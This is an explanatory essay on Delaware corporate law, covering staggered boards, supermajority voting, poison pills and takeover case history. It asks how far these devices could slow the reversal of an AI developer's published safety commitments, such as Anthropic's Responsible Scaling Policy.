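# Staggered boards and supermajority voting rules as brakes on reversing a company's AI safety commitments

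## What staggered boards, supermajority rules and safety frameworks are

A staggered board, also called a classified board, is a board of directors whose members stand for election in groups, usually a third each year, so shareholders need more than one annual meeting to replace a majority. A supermajority rule requires more than a simple majority of votes for a decision, often two-thirds or 80 per cent. American companies adopted both mainly as defences against hostile takeovers, which are attempts to gain control of a company against its board's wishes.

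Since 2023, developers of advanced AI systems have begun to publish safety frameworks, policies that set out which risks they test for and what they will do when a model reaches a given threshold. A company can weaken or abandon such a policy. Staggered boards and supermajority rules may therefore have a second use, since a board that outsiders cannot quickly replace might make that less likely. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, filed for a stock-market listing in October 2026, and according to a Reuters report on KSL, its board will split into three classes once most of its co-founders and their special voting shares are gone. Whether such an arrangement would protect a safety commitment depends on who inside a company has the power to drop one.

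### Who decides what in a Delaware corporation

Many large American companies, including Anthropic, are incorporated in Delaware, whose law divides authority among shareholders, directors and managers. Shareholders elect the directors and vote on a few major steps, such as most mergers. Under section 141 of the Delaware Code's *Directors and Officers*, the board manages the business or directs its management, unless the statute or the company's charter provides otherwise.

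A board decides by majority vote of the directors present, provided there is a quorum, which by default is a majority of all directors. On a board of nine, five directors make a quorum, and three of those five can decide for the whole company. *The Delaware Way*, the state's own introduction to its corporate law, explains that the board's decisions include long-term strategy and the hiring and firing of executives. Courts rarely interfere, because under the business judgment rule a judge will not second-guess directors who had no conflicting interest and who acted carefully and in good faith, even if the decision proves unwise. The chief executive and the other officers handle daily business on terms that the bylaws or the board set.

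Two documents bind all of these people. The charter, or certificate of incorporation, takes precedence over the other. Under section 242 of the Delaware Code, *Amendment of Certificate of Incorporation; Changes in Capital and Capital Stock*, the directors must first adopt a resolution proposing the change and declaring it advisable, and holders of a majority of the outstanding stock must then approve it. Shareholders therefore cannot start a charter amendment on their own, though directors can make minor changes, such as a change of name, without a shareholder vote.

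The bylaws rank below the charter and may not contradict it. They cover matters such as the number of directors and the conduct of meetings. Under section 109 of the Delaware Code's *Formation*, shareholders always keep the power to change the bylaws, and the charter may give directors the same power and usually does. Everything else a company writes about its own conduct, from its budget to its code of ethics, ranks lower still, and the board or the managers can normally rewrite it at will.

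### The devices on a board of nine

An investor wants to change the direction of an imaginary company with nine directors and 1,000 shares. If all nine seats come up for election every year, the investor can nominate nine candidates, ask the other shareholders to vote for them, and replace the whole board if they win. This is called a proxy contest, after the proxies by which shareholders authorise someone else to cast their votes.

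If a nine-member board is divided into three classes of three, with one class up for election each year, an investor who wins every available seat holds three seats after the first annual meeting and six after the second. Open Casebook's *Current US Debate (2016)* (2016) estimates that gaining control takes at least a year and a couple of months from the start of the campaign. In Delaware, unless the charter provides otherwise, shareholders can remove a director of a staggered board before the term ends only for cause, meaning serious misconduct or incapacity.

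Some staggered boards cause little delay because shareholders can get around them. The charter may let shareholders remove directors without cause. If the staggering rests on a bylaw that shareholders can change by ordinary vote, they can repeal it. They may also have the power to enlarge the board. If they added ten seats to a board of nine and filled them all with the investor's candidates, those candidates would have a majority. A staggered board is "effective" if the company has closed all these routes, and most claims about the strength of staggered boards apply only to effective ones.

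If the investor tries to buy the whole company instead, the board has a further defence, the poison pill. The board can adopt this plan without a shareholder vote, and it dilutes any buyer whose holding reaches a set limit without the board's consent. If the limit is 20 per cent and the investor reaches it with 200 shares, every other shareholder can buy one new share, at a steep discount, for each share already held. If they all do so, the company has 1,800 shares and the investor's 200 amount to 11 per cent. No sensible buyer triggers a pill, so one who faces a determined board has to replace the directors in a proxy contest, after which the new majority can withdraw the pill. How long that takes depends on how the directors' terms are staggered, and in the meantime the buyer must keep an offer open and the money for it tied up. According to Open Casebook, hardly any challenger has been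 willing to try.

A supermajority rule raises the vote needed for a change instead of delaying it. The charter may require a larger share of the votes than the statute does for any corporate action, and the effect depends heavily on whether the rule counts votes outstanding (all the votes that exist) or votes cast (those shareholders use). Suppose holders of 700 of the 1,000 shares vote. An ordinary charter amendment, which needs a majority of the outstanding stock, takes 501 votes, or about 72 per cent of those cast. A threshold of two-thirds of the outstanding stock takes 667, or about 95 per cent of those cast. A threshold of 80 per cent takes 800, which is impossible even if every shareholder who votes is in favour.

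Delaware law also prevents a simple majority from getting around a supermajority clause in the charter by repealing it first. Under section 242(b)(4), shareholders can alter or repeal such a clause only by the same enlarged vote that it requires.

### What a safety framework is in law

Staggered boards and supermajority rules do not apply to a safety framework by default. Anthropic published the first such framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI, counts eleven other companies that had followed by early 2026. In law, a safety framework is normally a company policy. It ranks below the bylaws, and the board, or managers to whom the board has delegated the matter, can revise it without asking the shareholders. Anthropic describes its policy as a "voluntary framework".

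A company can set its own procedure for changing its safety policy. When Anthropic introduced its policy, it said that changes would need the board's approval after consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees without a financial stake in the company. This adds a step and some outside scrutiny, but the directors still decide.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has had nine versions in under three years, five of them since February 2026. The history kept by Anthropic (2026) runs from version 1.0 to version 3.3 of May 2026, and *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect on 8 July. Many of the changes were clarifications, and some added oversight, such as the power version 3.2 gave the trust to request outside review of the company's risk reports. The company also promised frequent revision by calling the policy a living document. Still, in *Anthropic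 Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the commentator thezvi reasonably concluded that because "they can change the contents at any time", readers of the policy have to trust the people who run the company.

Legislation has begun to change this position in limited ways. Williams and Freund note that company frameworks served as a foundation for California's SB-53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's AI Act, and that Anthropic now publishes a separate compliance framework for its statutory duties. Directors cannot vote those duties away, because Delaware law forbids them to make a company break the law for profit. Promises that go beyond a developer's legal obligations can still be revised.

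### Reversal by replacement and reversal by incumbents

A safety commitment can be reversed in two ways. In a reversal by replacement, new directors or owners change the policy. The investor in the example wins a majority of the nine seats, or buys the company, and the new board cancels a testing requirement that it finds too expensive. In a reversal by incumbents, the directors and managers already in office change the policy.

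Staggered boards and shareholder supermajority rules directly slow a reversal of safety commitments only when it depends on replacing directors. They don't limit what current directors can decide. Three votes at a thinly attended meeting of the nine-member board would be enough to rewrite the safety framework, whether directors serve for one year or three. Neither device slows a change of chief executive, since the board makes that appointment.

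The best-known weakening of a safety framework so far came from a company's existing leadership. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place in time, arguing that a company that paused alone would fall behind less careful rivals. Williams and Freund point out that an escape clause had always made the commitment conditional, so the change was smaller than it looked to people who had thought the promise was binding. No takeover or proxy contest caused the change, so a staggered board would not have delayed it.

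The exception is a commitment written into the charter. Delaware allows a charter to limit the directors' powers, as long as the limit does not conflict with state law, and a clause may depend on outside events, including a decision by another person or body. A developer could in principle adopt a clause that bars it from releasing a model above a stated capability until a named outside evaluator has confirmed that certain safeguards work. Even a unanimous board could not lift that restriction alone. It would have to propose an amendment and win the votes of a majority of the outstanding stock, or more if the charter required it. A court might still have to decide whether a particular clause restricted the directors too much.

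The charter could instead protect the procedure, for instance by requiring seven of nine directors to approve any weakening of the framework. Companies may also put such a rule in the bylaws, but it is less secure there because a board with power over the bylaws might be able to repeal it. A shareholder vote restrains incumbents only if they do not control the votes. Anthropic's seven co-founders will hold 50.1 per cent of the voting power on certain matters, according to the report on KSL. That share is enough to win a simple-majority vote, but under a two-thirds rule they would need support from other shareholders.

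Staggered terms may also make directors less likely to abandon a costly policy. Directors who expect to lose their seats next spring may drop the policy to stay on the board, while those with two years left have less reason to. But staggering also protects a board that has already broken its promise, because shareholders who wanted to restore the old policy by electing new directors would have to win two elections, as a hostile buyer would.

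### Two views of protected boards

Critics hold that such protection shelters poor managers. When a company is badly run, its shares trade below what they would be worth under better management, and a buyer can profit by taking control and replacing its managers. The prospect of a takeover keeps managers attentive, even at companies that never receive a bid. Critics argue that delaying takeovers weakens this threat and leaves assets with people who use them badly. At an AI developer, bad management could include neglecting safety, which nobody outside the boardroom could then correct quickly. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that its governance structure may make it hard for voting shareholders to replace directors and managers, as Jarvis (2026) reported in *Anthropic's 'Existential Risks' Warning Sets Stage For AI IPOs*.

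Managers and their advisers argue that protection lets a board pursue long-term value without yielding to short-term pressure from the stock market. Some promises cost money immediately but bring benefits that come late or never show in the accounts. Safety testing, for example, may delay a product this quarter, while the accident it prevents never appears in the results. Employees, customers or governments who rely on a promise also have reason to care how soon a new majority could withdraw it. The argument assumes that markets undervalue such policies, and that directors free of market pressure will use their freedom to keep promises rather than to make their own lives easier. The first assumption is far from obvious. Open Casebook treats the case for accountability as easy to grasp, but leaves its readers to work out why stock markets would press boards towards the short term at all.

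### What the different kinds of evidence can settle

Statutes and court rulings set the minimum delay that a determined majority of shareholders would face, and they show which gaps a company has to close. To learn whether anyone waits that long, one needs the record of takeover fights and charter votes, which is incomplete because a buyer deterred by a staggered board never starts a fight.

Studies of share prices and firm value help to assess the two views, but only from the investors' side. A lower share price could mean that protected managers are lazy, that they are keeping an expensive promise, or that the companies were already weak when they adopted protection. The campaigns to end staggered boards are evidence of how well such protections survive when large investors oppose them. Research on whether protected companies treat customers, suppliers and employees differently comes closest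 to the question about safety, but these groups have commercial relationships with the company and can usually take their business elsewhere. By contrast, people exposed to the risks of an AI system often have no contract with its developer.

An AI developer's charter can determine which commitments bind its board. Most of these provisions are so new that no court or hostile bidder has tested them. Too few companies have replaced their boards or cut back their safety commitments to support a rate or a forecast, but these cases do show which of the two routes the reversals took. How long a delay should last is partly a question of theory, because it depends on how fast the technology moves and how often the original commitment turns out to have been a mistake.

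## What statutes and court rulings allow

Delaware law gives companies wide freedom to slow the replacement of their directors, within limits that judges have set case by case. Most of these cases begin in the Court of Chancery, and some are appealed to the Delaware Supreme Court. The rulings determine how long a sitting board can count on keeping its seats, and they prohibit some of the stronger protections a founder might want for a safety commitment.

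### How directors gain and lose seats

Section 141(d) of the Delaware Code lets a company divide its directors into as many as three classes. The company can do so in its charter, its initial bylaws or a bylaw adopted by shareholders, so directors cannot stagger their own terms by rewriting the bylaws. The classes need not be equal in size. If a board of nine were split into classes of five, two and two, shareholders could replace a majority in the year the class of five was up for election. Most companies avoid this by committing to classes as nearly equal as possible, according to *The Powerful Antitakeover Force of Staggered Boards* (Bebchuk, Coates and Subramanian, 2002).

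Section 141(k) normally lets holders of a majority of the shares entitled to vote remove any director at any time. One exception protects directors on staggered boards from removal without cause. Another applies to cumulative voting, which lets shareholders put all their votes on one candidate. Under that system, a minority large enough to elect a director can also block that director's removal without cause.

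If a director dies or resigns, section 223 of Delaware's corporation law lets the remaining directors choose a successor unless the charter or bylaws provide otherwise. On a staggered board, the successor serves until the next election for that class of directors. If a director resigns soon after winning a three-year term, the successor may therefore not face a shareholder vote for almost three years. This favours the directors who remain, whatever their view of a safety policy. If a director who had defended such a policy resigned, the colleagues who opposed it could choose the replacement.

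Section 211 requires an annual meeting to elect directors, on a date set in the bylaws or by a method they provide. If 13 months pass without one, any shareholder or director can ask the Court of Chancery to order a meeting. Enforcing the limit depends on someone going to court. In 2003 MFC, a shareholder of Equidyne, sued the company four days before the 13 months ran out. The Delaware Court of Chancery observed that Equidyne could no longer comply, because it had not set a date and its bylaws required ten days' notice of any meeting.

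Shareholders may also be able to act between annual meetings. Under section 211(d) of the Delaware Code, only the board or people authorised by the charter or bylaws can call a special meeting. Section 228 lets shareholders act by written consent, without a meeting, if the holders of enough shares sign to have carried the vote at a meeting where every share was present and voting. Shareholders have this right by default, but a company can remove it, and many do.

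### The test for an effective staggered board

Bebchuk and colleagues set three conditions for a staggered board that shareholders cannot readily get around: the charter establishes the staggered terms, directors can be removed only for cause, and shareholders cannot "pack" the board by adding seats.

A bylaw gives less protection than the charter, which shareholders cannot amend on their own. Citadel's initial bylaws staggered its directors' terms, but in *Roven v. Cotter* (1988) the Delaware Court of Chancery allowed shareholders to end the staggering by amending the charter and then to remove a director without cause. Directors evidently have no right to finish a staggered term once the company has validly abolished staggering. A bylaw can still protect almost as well as a charter provision if shareholders need a supermajority to change it, or if the charter requires the board to approve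 any change.

Packing the board is possible because section 141(b) leaves the number of directors to the bylaws unless the charter fixes it. A company is therefore exposed if its charter staggers the board but does not address the board's size. It can guard against packing by reserving to the board the power to set the number of seats and fill new ones, or by requiring a supermajority vote to change the bylaws.

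Courts limit how directors can defend against board packing. In *Blasius Industries v. Atlas Corp.* (1988), a challenger asked shareholders for written consents to enlarge a board from seven seats to fifteen and elect eight new members. The directors added two seats to frustrate the plan. Chancellor William Allen struck down their action because the legitimacy of directors' power rests on the shareholders' right to elect them. The directors had acted after the campaign began, and a restriction already in the charter would have been much harder to attack.

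A charter can protect some board seats more strongly than staggering does. Under section 141(d), it may give one class of stock the right to elect its own directors, with terms and voting powers set by the charter. Only that class can then remove those directors without cause. Under section 242(b)(2), the class must also separately approve any charter amendment that would harm its special rights. The holder of such stock keeps this veto no matter how many board elections a newcomer wins. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust relies on this type of stock.

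### A calendar for nine seats

Suppose a company with nine directors holds its annual meeting on 12 May every year, and a newcomer needs five seats for a majority. To isolate the effect of the rules, Bebchuk and colleagues assume that the newcomer has unlimited patience and every shareholder's support, and that the sitting directors resist throughout. On those assumptions, the newcomer takes control on the following dates.

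| Newcomer appears | Directors removable by written consent | All nine seats elected each May | Effective staggered board |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 May 2027 | Within weeks | 12 May 2027 (1 day) | 12 May 2028 (12 months) |
| 13 May 2027 | Within weeks | 12 May 2028 (12 months) | 12 May 2029 (24 months) |
| 12 November 2027 | Within weeks | 12 May 2028 (6 months) | 12 May 2029 (18 months) |

The middle column assumes that shareholders cannot act between meetings. If newcomers are equally likely to appear on any day, the average wait is six months for the annually elected board and eighteen months for the staggered one. The true averages are probably a little shorter. Bebchuk and colleagues found that over half of annual meetings fall in April and May, and that hostile bids are slightly more common in the two or three months beforehand.

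Written consent can be very fast. In June 1995 IBM offered to buy the software company Lotus and asked shareholders for consents to replace all six directors. Lotus agreed to a deal in less than a week.

The table leaves out the time needed to prepare a campaign. If the company's bylaws required nominations three months before the meeting, a newcomer would have to appear by 12 February to compete in May. The staggered board would then keep control for 15 to 27 months, and the annually elected board for 3 to 15. Directors might also gain a few weeks by holding meetings 13 months apart. A settlement with the newcomer or the directors' resignation could shorten these periods.

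With cumulative voting, a challenger may need a third annual election to win control of a staggered board. If insiders hold 34 per cent of the votes, they can keep one of the three seats up for election each year, so after two meetings the challenger has four of the nine seats, one short of a majority. In the study by Bebchuk and colleagues, only about a tenth of the companies with staggered boards had cumulative voting.

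Delaware does not allow a board whose nine members all stand for election together once every three years. Under such a board, a newcomer seeking control would wait eighteen months on average, the same as under a staggered board, but the wait could be as short as a day or as long as three years. Staggering rules out both the very short and the very long waits. A takeover bidder cannot avoid the first year by timing its bid, which is why Bebchuk and colleagues rate the effective staggered board as the stronger defence. If only a new board would reverse a safety commitment, staggering protects the commitment for roughly a year with certainty, and for at most a little more than two years if the newcomer keeps shareholders' support.

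A bidder facing a staggered board also has to win two elections. Shareholders are reluctant to elect a bidder's candidates unless the bidder has named a price, and that price must stay open until the second election. Bebchuk and colleagues give the example of a company worth $100 a share, which in a year will be worth either $130 or $70, and which would be worth 20 per cent more in the bidder's hands. Suppose the bidder commits itself to $110. If the value rises to $130, shareholders will refuse to sell. If it falls to $70, they will sell, and the bidder will have paid $110 for something worth $84 to it. The offer therefore protects shareholders against a fall in value for a year at no charge.

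An investor who wanted to change an AI developer's policy without buying the company would not face this pricing problem, but would have to persuade shareholders on the merits. Contests for control without an offer to buy seldom succeed.

### The arithmetic of thresholds

Section 102(b)(4) lets a charter raise the threshold for votes by directors as well as by shareholders. If the threshold is a percentage of votes outstanding, a proposal needs a share of the votes cast equal to that threshold divided by turnout.

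| Votes outstanding required | 60% turnout | 75% turnout | 90% turnout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | Just over 83% of votes cast | Just over 67% | Just over 56% |
| Two-thirds | Impossible | 89% | 74% |
| 80% | Impossible | Impossible | 89% |

A two-thirds voting requirement is weaker if it is based on votes cast instead of votes outstanding. At 75 per cent turnout, two-thirds of the votes cast is only half of the votes outstanding.

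A high threshold also gives power to small blocks. If 75 per cent of shares are voted and a proposal needs two-thirds of all outstanding shares, holders of a little over 8 per cent can defeat it even if everyone else who votes supports it. Managers often hold that much. At Circon, a medical-device company that U.S. Surgical tried to buy in 1996, insiders held about 25 per cent, and shareholders could change the bylaws only with two-thirds of the outstanding shares. To pack the board, U.S. Surgical needed the votes of 89 per cent of the shares that insiders did not own. It could lose only about 8 per cent of the company's shares to opposition or abstention, and 10 to 15 per cent usually go unvoted in a proxy contest. U.S. Surgical instead tried to win seats through the staggered elections.

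Section 242(b)(4) allows a supermajority clause to be repealed only by the same enlarged vote the clause requires, whether it governs votes of shareholders or directors. If a charter required seven of nine directors to approve any weakening of the safety framework, seven would also have to approve deleting that requirement, and the shareholders would still have to vote on the deletion. No comparable rule applies when the company adopts the clause. Once the directors have proposed it, holders of 51 per cent of the outstanding stock can impose an 80 per cent threshold, which can then be removed only with an 80 per cent vote.

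Section 242(c) also allows the board to abandon a charter amendment after shareholders have approved it, if the resolution proposing the amendment reserved that right. A board that reserved the right could therefore decline to file an amendment ending its staggered terms, even after shareholders voted for it.

A supermajority clause that mentions only "amendment" of the charter may be avoidable through a merger. A merger agreement can replace a company's charter, and a merger ordinarily needs only a majority of the outstanding stock. Under Delaware's doctrine of independent legal significance, an action that is valid under one part of the statute stands even if it achieves what another part would have made harder. Careful drafters therefore extend the supermajority to mergers and similar transactions.

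### Airgas and Air Products, 2009 to 2011

The calendar for nine seats holds only if annual meetings are about a year apart. In 2010 a bidder tried to shorten that interval, and the dispute produced the leading ruling on how long directors on a staggered board serve.

Airgas, a distributor of industrial gases in the United States, had nine directors in three equal classes, a poison pill that took effect at 15 per cent ownership, and a charter that required a 67 per cent vote to remove directors. In October 2009 Air Products offered to buy it for $60 a share in stock, which the Airgas board called far too low. On 4 February 2010 Air Products announced an all-cash offer at the same price, and a week later it put the offer directly to shareholders. It also nominated three candidates for the board.

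*Staggered Boards and Annual Meetings* (Clouser 2012) describes how both sides then tried to change when Airgas held its annual meetings. In April the Airgas directors amended the bylaws, which had required the annual meeting to take place by August, so that they could choose the date themselves, and they chose 15 September. Air Products proposed a bylaw requiring Airgas to hold its 2011 meeting, and every later one, in January. The second class of directors would then face election after four months instead of twelve. If Air Products won again, it would have six of the nine seats about eleven months after its public offer, instead of around nineteen on the usual schedule.

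Shareholders elected all three Air Products candidates on 15 September. The January bylaw received 51 per cent of the votes cast but only 45.8 per cent of the shares entitled to vote, implying a turnout of roughly 90 per cent. All four leading proxy advisers, which recommend how institutional investors should vote, had opposed the bylaw, although at least one, ISS, backed the candidates. Airgas sued to invalidate the bylaw, arguing that it was inconsistent with the company's staggered terms and so needed 67 per cent.

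The charter provided that directors' terms ended at "the annual meeting" in the third year after their election. On 8 October the Court of Chancery upheld the January bylaw. It found the wording ambiguous and followed the established principle that courts resolve doubts in favour of shareholders' voting rights. It reasoned that "annual" could mean once in each year, and that holding the meeting early did not remove any directors because their terms ended at the annual meeting, whenever that was. The court also read the 13-month limit in section 211 as a maximum, intended to protect shareholders from boards that put off elections, and found that it required no minimum interval.

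The Delaware Supreme Court reversed this on 23 November. It also found the wording ambiguous, so it looked at how companies and lawyers had understood the phrase. Of the 89 large Delaware companies it considered, 58 used language like that of Airgas, and 46 of those had told their shareholders that directors served three-year terms. Earlier judgments and the American Bar Association's model forms supported the same reading. The court concluded that directors were entitled to terms of about three years, though the length did not have to be exact. The January bylaw would have cut one class's term to two years and four months, which amounted to removing those directors without the 67 per cent vote required by the charter.

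Clouser objects that companies could choose between two standard formulas, one of which expressly promised three-year terms, and that Airgas had chosen the other. He also argues that the judges acknowledged the rule favouring shareholders but didn't apply it, and that the decision ties a company with a staggered board to roughly the same meeting date every year. By the court's logic, he adds, the Airgas directors had themselves broken the rule on term length when they delayed the 2010 meeting, because some terms would exceed 37 months. This last objection is weaker than the others, because a delay of a month or so fits easily within a term of "about" three years. It remains unclear how much earlier a company can hold its meeting before the change counts as removing directors.

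The ruling gave the one-year minimum a firm legal basis. If a company's charter uses either formula, a challenger with 51 per cent of the votes cast cannot force two elections within a few months. In February 2011 the Court of Chancery also declined to order Airgas to withdraw its poison pill, and Air Products gave up. Open Casebook summarises the resulting law as allowing a Delaware board to keep a pill for as long as it likes merely because it believes the offer price is too low.

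### Locks that the courts have refused

Companies have also tried to get the benefits of a staggered board without having one. VAALCO Energy ended its staggered terms in 2009 but kept a charter clause that allowed directors to be removed only for cause. According to Jones Day's *Delaware Court of Chancery Invalidates For Cause Removal Requirement for Unclassified Boards* (2016), an investor group called Group 42 began seeking written consents in November 2015 to replace a majority of the directors, and the board announced that any such removal would be void.

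*Delaware Court Invalidates Commonly Used Corporate Classified Board Provision* (2016) describes the investors' argument that section 141(k) lets a company require cause for removing directors only if it has a staggered board or cumulative voting. VAALCO replied that section 141(d) refers to "1, 2 or 3 classes", and that a board elected every year was a classified board with one class. Vice Chancellor Travis Laster ruled for the investors on 21 December 2015. The National Law Review reports that he twice called a one-class classified board "oxymoronic" and noted that VAALCO had never told its shareholders it was adopting one.

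When a company gives up staggered terms, its directors also lose their protection against removal without cause. Shareholders can then replace a majority of the board in weeks rather than a year or more, unless the company has barred them from acting by written consent and from calling special meetings.

In *Frechter v. Zier*, decided in January 2017, the Court of Chancery rejected another substitute, a bylaw of the weight-loss company Nutrisystem that required two-thirds of the voting power to remove a director. The court held that a bylaw could not raise the threshold because section 141(k) lets the holders of a majority remove directors. A charter provision has a stronger legal basis because section 102(b)(4) expressly permits a charter to require a larger vote. The 67 per cent removal rule that the Supreme Court relied on in the Airgas case was in the charter.

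*Quickturn Design Systems v. Shapiro* (1998) is the case that bears most directly on safety policies. In the 1990s some boards adopted "dead hand" poison pills, which only the directors who had adopted them, or successors those directors approved, could withdraw. Others adopted "slow hand" pills, which a newly elected board could not withdraw for a set time. In *Quickturn*, the Delaware Supreme Court struck down a slow-hand pill because section 141(a) of Delaware's corporation law gives each board full authority to manage the company, and any limit on that authority has to be in the charter.

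Delaware rejects some limits on future directors' power over a poison pill. By the same reasoning, a board resolution that barred future directors from weakening a safety framework for two years would probably not be binding. Charter clauses don't have this problem. The rules also vary by state. Bebchuk and colleagues note that Maryland allows directors to limit their successors' power over a pill for up to 180 days, and that courts applying Pennsylvania and Georgia law have accepted restrictions that Delaware rejects.

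### A supermajority that legislators removed

A company can also rely on voting thresholds set by statute instead of its own charter, but a legislature can then lower them. Delaware has lowered them for public benefit corporations. These for-profit companies, which include Anthropic, have charters that name a public benefit, and their directors must balance it against shareholders' financial interests.

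When Delaware introduced the public benefit corporation in 2013, an ordinary company needed the approval of 90 per cent of its outstanding shares to become one, and a public benefit corporation needed two-thirds to give up the status. In 2015 legislators lowered the threshold for becoming one to two-thirds. In 2020 they abolished both thresholds, leaving the normal rule for charter amendments, which is a majority of the outstanding stock.

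The entry vote protected investors who had bought shares in a conventional company, while the exit vote made it harder to abandon the stated benefit. The change that lowered the entry threshold made it easier for existing companies to convert, but it also removed the supermajority requirement for leaving. At 75 per cent turnout, the support needed to leave fell from 89 per cent of the votes cast to about 67 per cent. Shareholders still cannot force an exit on an unwilling board, but a board that favours leaving needs much less shareholder support than it would have in 2019.

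Delaware has since relaxed other voting requirements. Since 2023, listed companies have been able to change their number of authorised shares if more votes are cast for the change than against it, rather than needing a majority of all shares. A 2026 act, in force since 1 August, clarified that a common older type of charter clause does not by itself opt a company out of this rule. Delaware also rewrote section 144 in 2025, but those changes concern deals with directors and controlling shareholders. Section 141, which covers board classes and the removal of directors, has not changed since 2020, and the 2026 act did not change section 242(b)(4).

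An AI developer that wants to require a two-thirds vote before it can drop its public benefit status must therefore write that requirement into its charter, where section 242(b)(4) would protect it from repeal by a smaller vote. Outside the company, only the legislature could weaken that protection, and given its record since 2013, it might.

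## What happened in takeover fights and charter votes

A hostile buyer needs at least a year to outvote the directors of an effective staggered board in Delaware. Whether buyers wait that long depends on their money and patience, and the fullest evidence on this comes from the late 1990s. In 1998, 59 per cent of a large sample of major American companies had a staggered board, and by 2001 more than 70 per cent of companies going public had one.

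### Hostile bids from 1996 to 2000

Bebchuk and colleagues assembled 92 hostile bids for American companies, all of which began and ended between January 1996 and December 2000. They found the bids in a commercial database of mergers and checked the outcomes against newspaper reports and the companies' filings with the Securities and Exchange Commission. Earlier researchers had concentrated on whether a target had a poison pill. Bebchuk and colleagues also read each target's charter and bylaws to see whether shareholders could get round staggered terms by removing directors or packing the board. Shareholders could do so at 11 of the 56 targets with staggered boards, which left 45 targets with effective staggered boards to compare with 47 others.

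More than two-thirds of the targets had a poison pill before the bid, and the rest adopted one afterwards. Every bidder therefore had to win the directors' consent or replace them.

Bebchuk and colleagues counted a "ballot box victory" whenever a bidder won control of the board by election or the target agreed to sell shortly before a vote its directors expected to lose. No bidder won such a victory against an effective staggered board. Only U.S. Surgical, in its bid for Circon, reached even a first election. It won two seats in October 1997, more than a year after making its offer, and would almost certainly have gained a majority at the second election in October 1998. But in June 1998 U.S. Surgical sold itself to Tyco, which had a policy against hostile acquisitions and dropped the bid. That September Circon's directors sold the company to Maxxim Medical for 17 per cent less than U.S.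 Surgical had first offered.

Bebchuk and colleagues found four more bidders outside their sample that had won a first election against an effective staggered board. One of them, the timber company Weyerhaeuser, won a third of the board seats at its rival Willamette in 2001 and negotiated a friendly purchase the following January. The other three, which bid for Wallace Computer, Younkers and Carver Bancorp, never gained control. When the three researchers presented their work at New York University in 2001, some practitioners said they remembered a bidder winning two elections, but nobody could name one.

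Elections, or the threat of them, worked better against the other boards. Philips began collecting written consents from shareholders of the chipmaker VLSI in March 1999, and VLSI agreed to a sale in May at $21 a share, up from Philips's original offer of $17. Rexene, a target of Huntsman, entered talks two days before a special meeting at which shareholders could have replaced its directors, and was then sold. At HEI, the bidder Fant Industries went through with the vote, won four seats and replaced the chief executive.

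The table shows who owned the targets nine months and thirty months after each bid.

| Outcome | Effective staggered board (45 targets) | Other boards (47 targets) |
|---|---|---|
| Independent after 9 months | 27 (60%) | 16 (34%) |
| First bidder the owner after 9 months | 7 (16%) | 15 (32%) |
| Another buyer the owner after 9 months | 11 (24%) | 16 (34%) |
| Independent after 30 months | 21 (47%) | 11 (23%) |
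| First bidder the owner after 30 months | 7 (16%) | 16 (34%) |
| Another buyer the owner after 30 months | 17 (38%) | 20 (43%) |

The two groups differed in other ways; for example, targets with effective staggered boards were larger and more of them had supermajority rules. Bebchuk and colleagues adjusted for deal size, other defences, the bidder's tactics and incorporation in Delaware. After these adjustments, an effective staggered board raised the average target's chance of staying independent from 34 to 61 per cent. It cut the first bidder's chance of success from 34 to 14 per cent and the chance of a sale to someone else from 32 to 25 per cent.

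The first bidders owned seven of the 45 protected companies after nine months and the same seven after thirty. Other buyers raised their total from 11 to 17 over the same period, so more than half of the protected companies had new owners after two and a half years. No bidder had won control by election, so the directors must have agreed to these sales, though some were under heavy pressure from investors. A new owner can rewrite a company's policies, including its safety commitments, whether the directors fought the sale or arranged it. A staggered board let directors choose the buyer and the timing, but how well it protected a safety policy would depend on whether they cared about the policy when they chose.

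Staying independent is also a poor measure of whether a company kept its policies. Bebchuk and colleagues recorded ownership and share returns but did not examine what the surviving boards did with their earlier plans. A long takeover fight can change a company even if the bidder loses. Circon's chief executive, Richard Auhll, recalled spending heavily on incentives that failed to keep the sales force, while sales stayed flat for the 26 months of the fight. An AI developer in the same position could lose the researchers who run its safety tests, and its written policy might survive with few people left to carry it out.

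### Why a second election deters more than a longer wait

Delay explains only part of these results. Bebchuk and colleagues compare two companies that a bidder could take control of in fifteen months. The first elects its whole board every two years, which Delaware does not allow, and has its next election in fifteen months. The second has an effective staggered board, with one election in three months and another a year after that. The wait is the same, but a bidder for the second company faces a much harder task.

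A bidder that must win two elections has to name its price earlier than a bidder that needs only one. In the example, a $100 share will be worth either $130 or $70 in a year, and 20 per cent more to the bidder. Two elections force the bidder to commit to a price before it knows which value the share will have. With a single election, it can wait, then offer between $130 and $156 in the good case or between $70 and $84 in the bad one, and both sides gain from the sale. A bidder facing two elections could limit its risk by offering less, but that would make the first election harder to win.

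Shareholders also get little from the first election. A bidder that wins a third of the seats cannot withdraw the poison pill. Its directors may disrupt the board and pass inside information to the bidder, and shareholders benefit only if the bidder returns a year later and completes the purchase. Before the 1997 vote, Auhll told Circon's staff that U.S. Surgical could win two seats and "little actually changes". "We were surrounded," Charles Elson, who won one of those seats, later said of the boardroom.

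Directors therefore have good reason to hold on after losing one election. Before poison pills existed, a bidder could buy a majority of the shares, and the directors of a staggered board would normally resign because they were certain to lose the next election too. The pill stops a bidder from buying that majority, so one defeat no longer settles the outcome, and circumstances can change over the following year. The Circon director George Cloutier advised Auhll to wait because "You never know what is going to happen", and U.S. Surgical later disappeared. At Wallace Computer the share price rose past the bid, and at Younkers a buyer that the board preferred appeared.

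An investor who wanted to change an AI developer's safety policy without buying the company would not have to pay a takeover price, but would still have only a minority of the board after one successful election. On a staggered board of nine, the investor's three directors could argue against the policy but could not repeal it without winning over some of the other six.

### What resistance cost shareholders

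Shareholders did much better when their company was sold. Bebchuk and colleagues found that, from a month before the bid to nine months after it, shareholders earned an average return of 55 per cent if the target was sold and 18 per cent if it stayed independent. By thirty months after the bid, the average returns were 80 and 25 per cent.

Successful buyers paid slightly more for companies with effective staggered boards, 54 per cent above the earlier market price compared with 50 per cent for the others. That gap is small enough to be chance, so it isn't clear evidence that protected directors bargained for a better price. Across all the companies, whether sold or still independent, nine-month returns were 32 per cent with an effective staggered board and 43 per cent without one. Bebchuk and colleagues put the loss at around 8 to 10 per cent.

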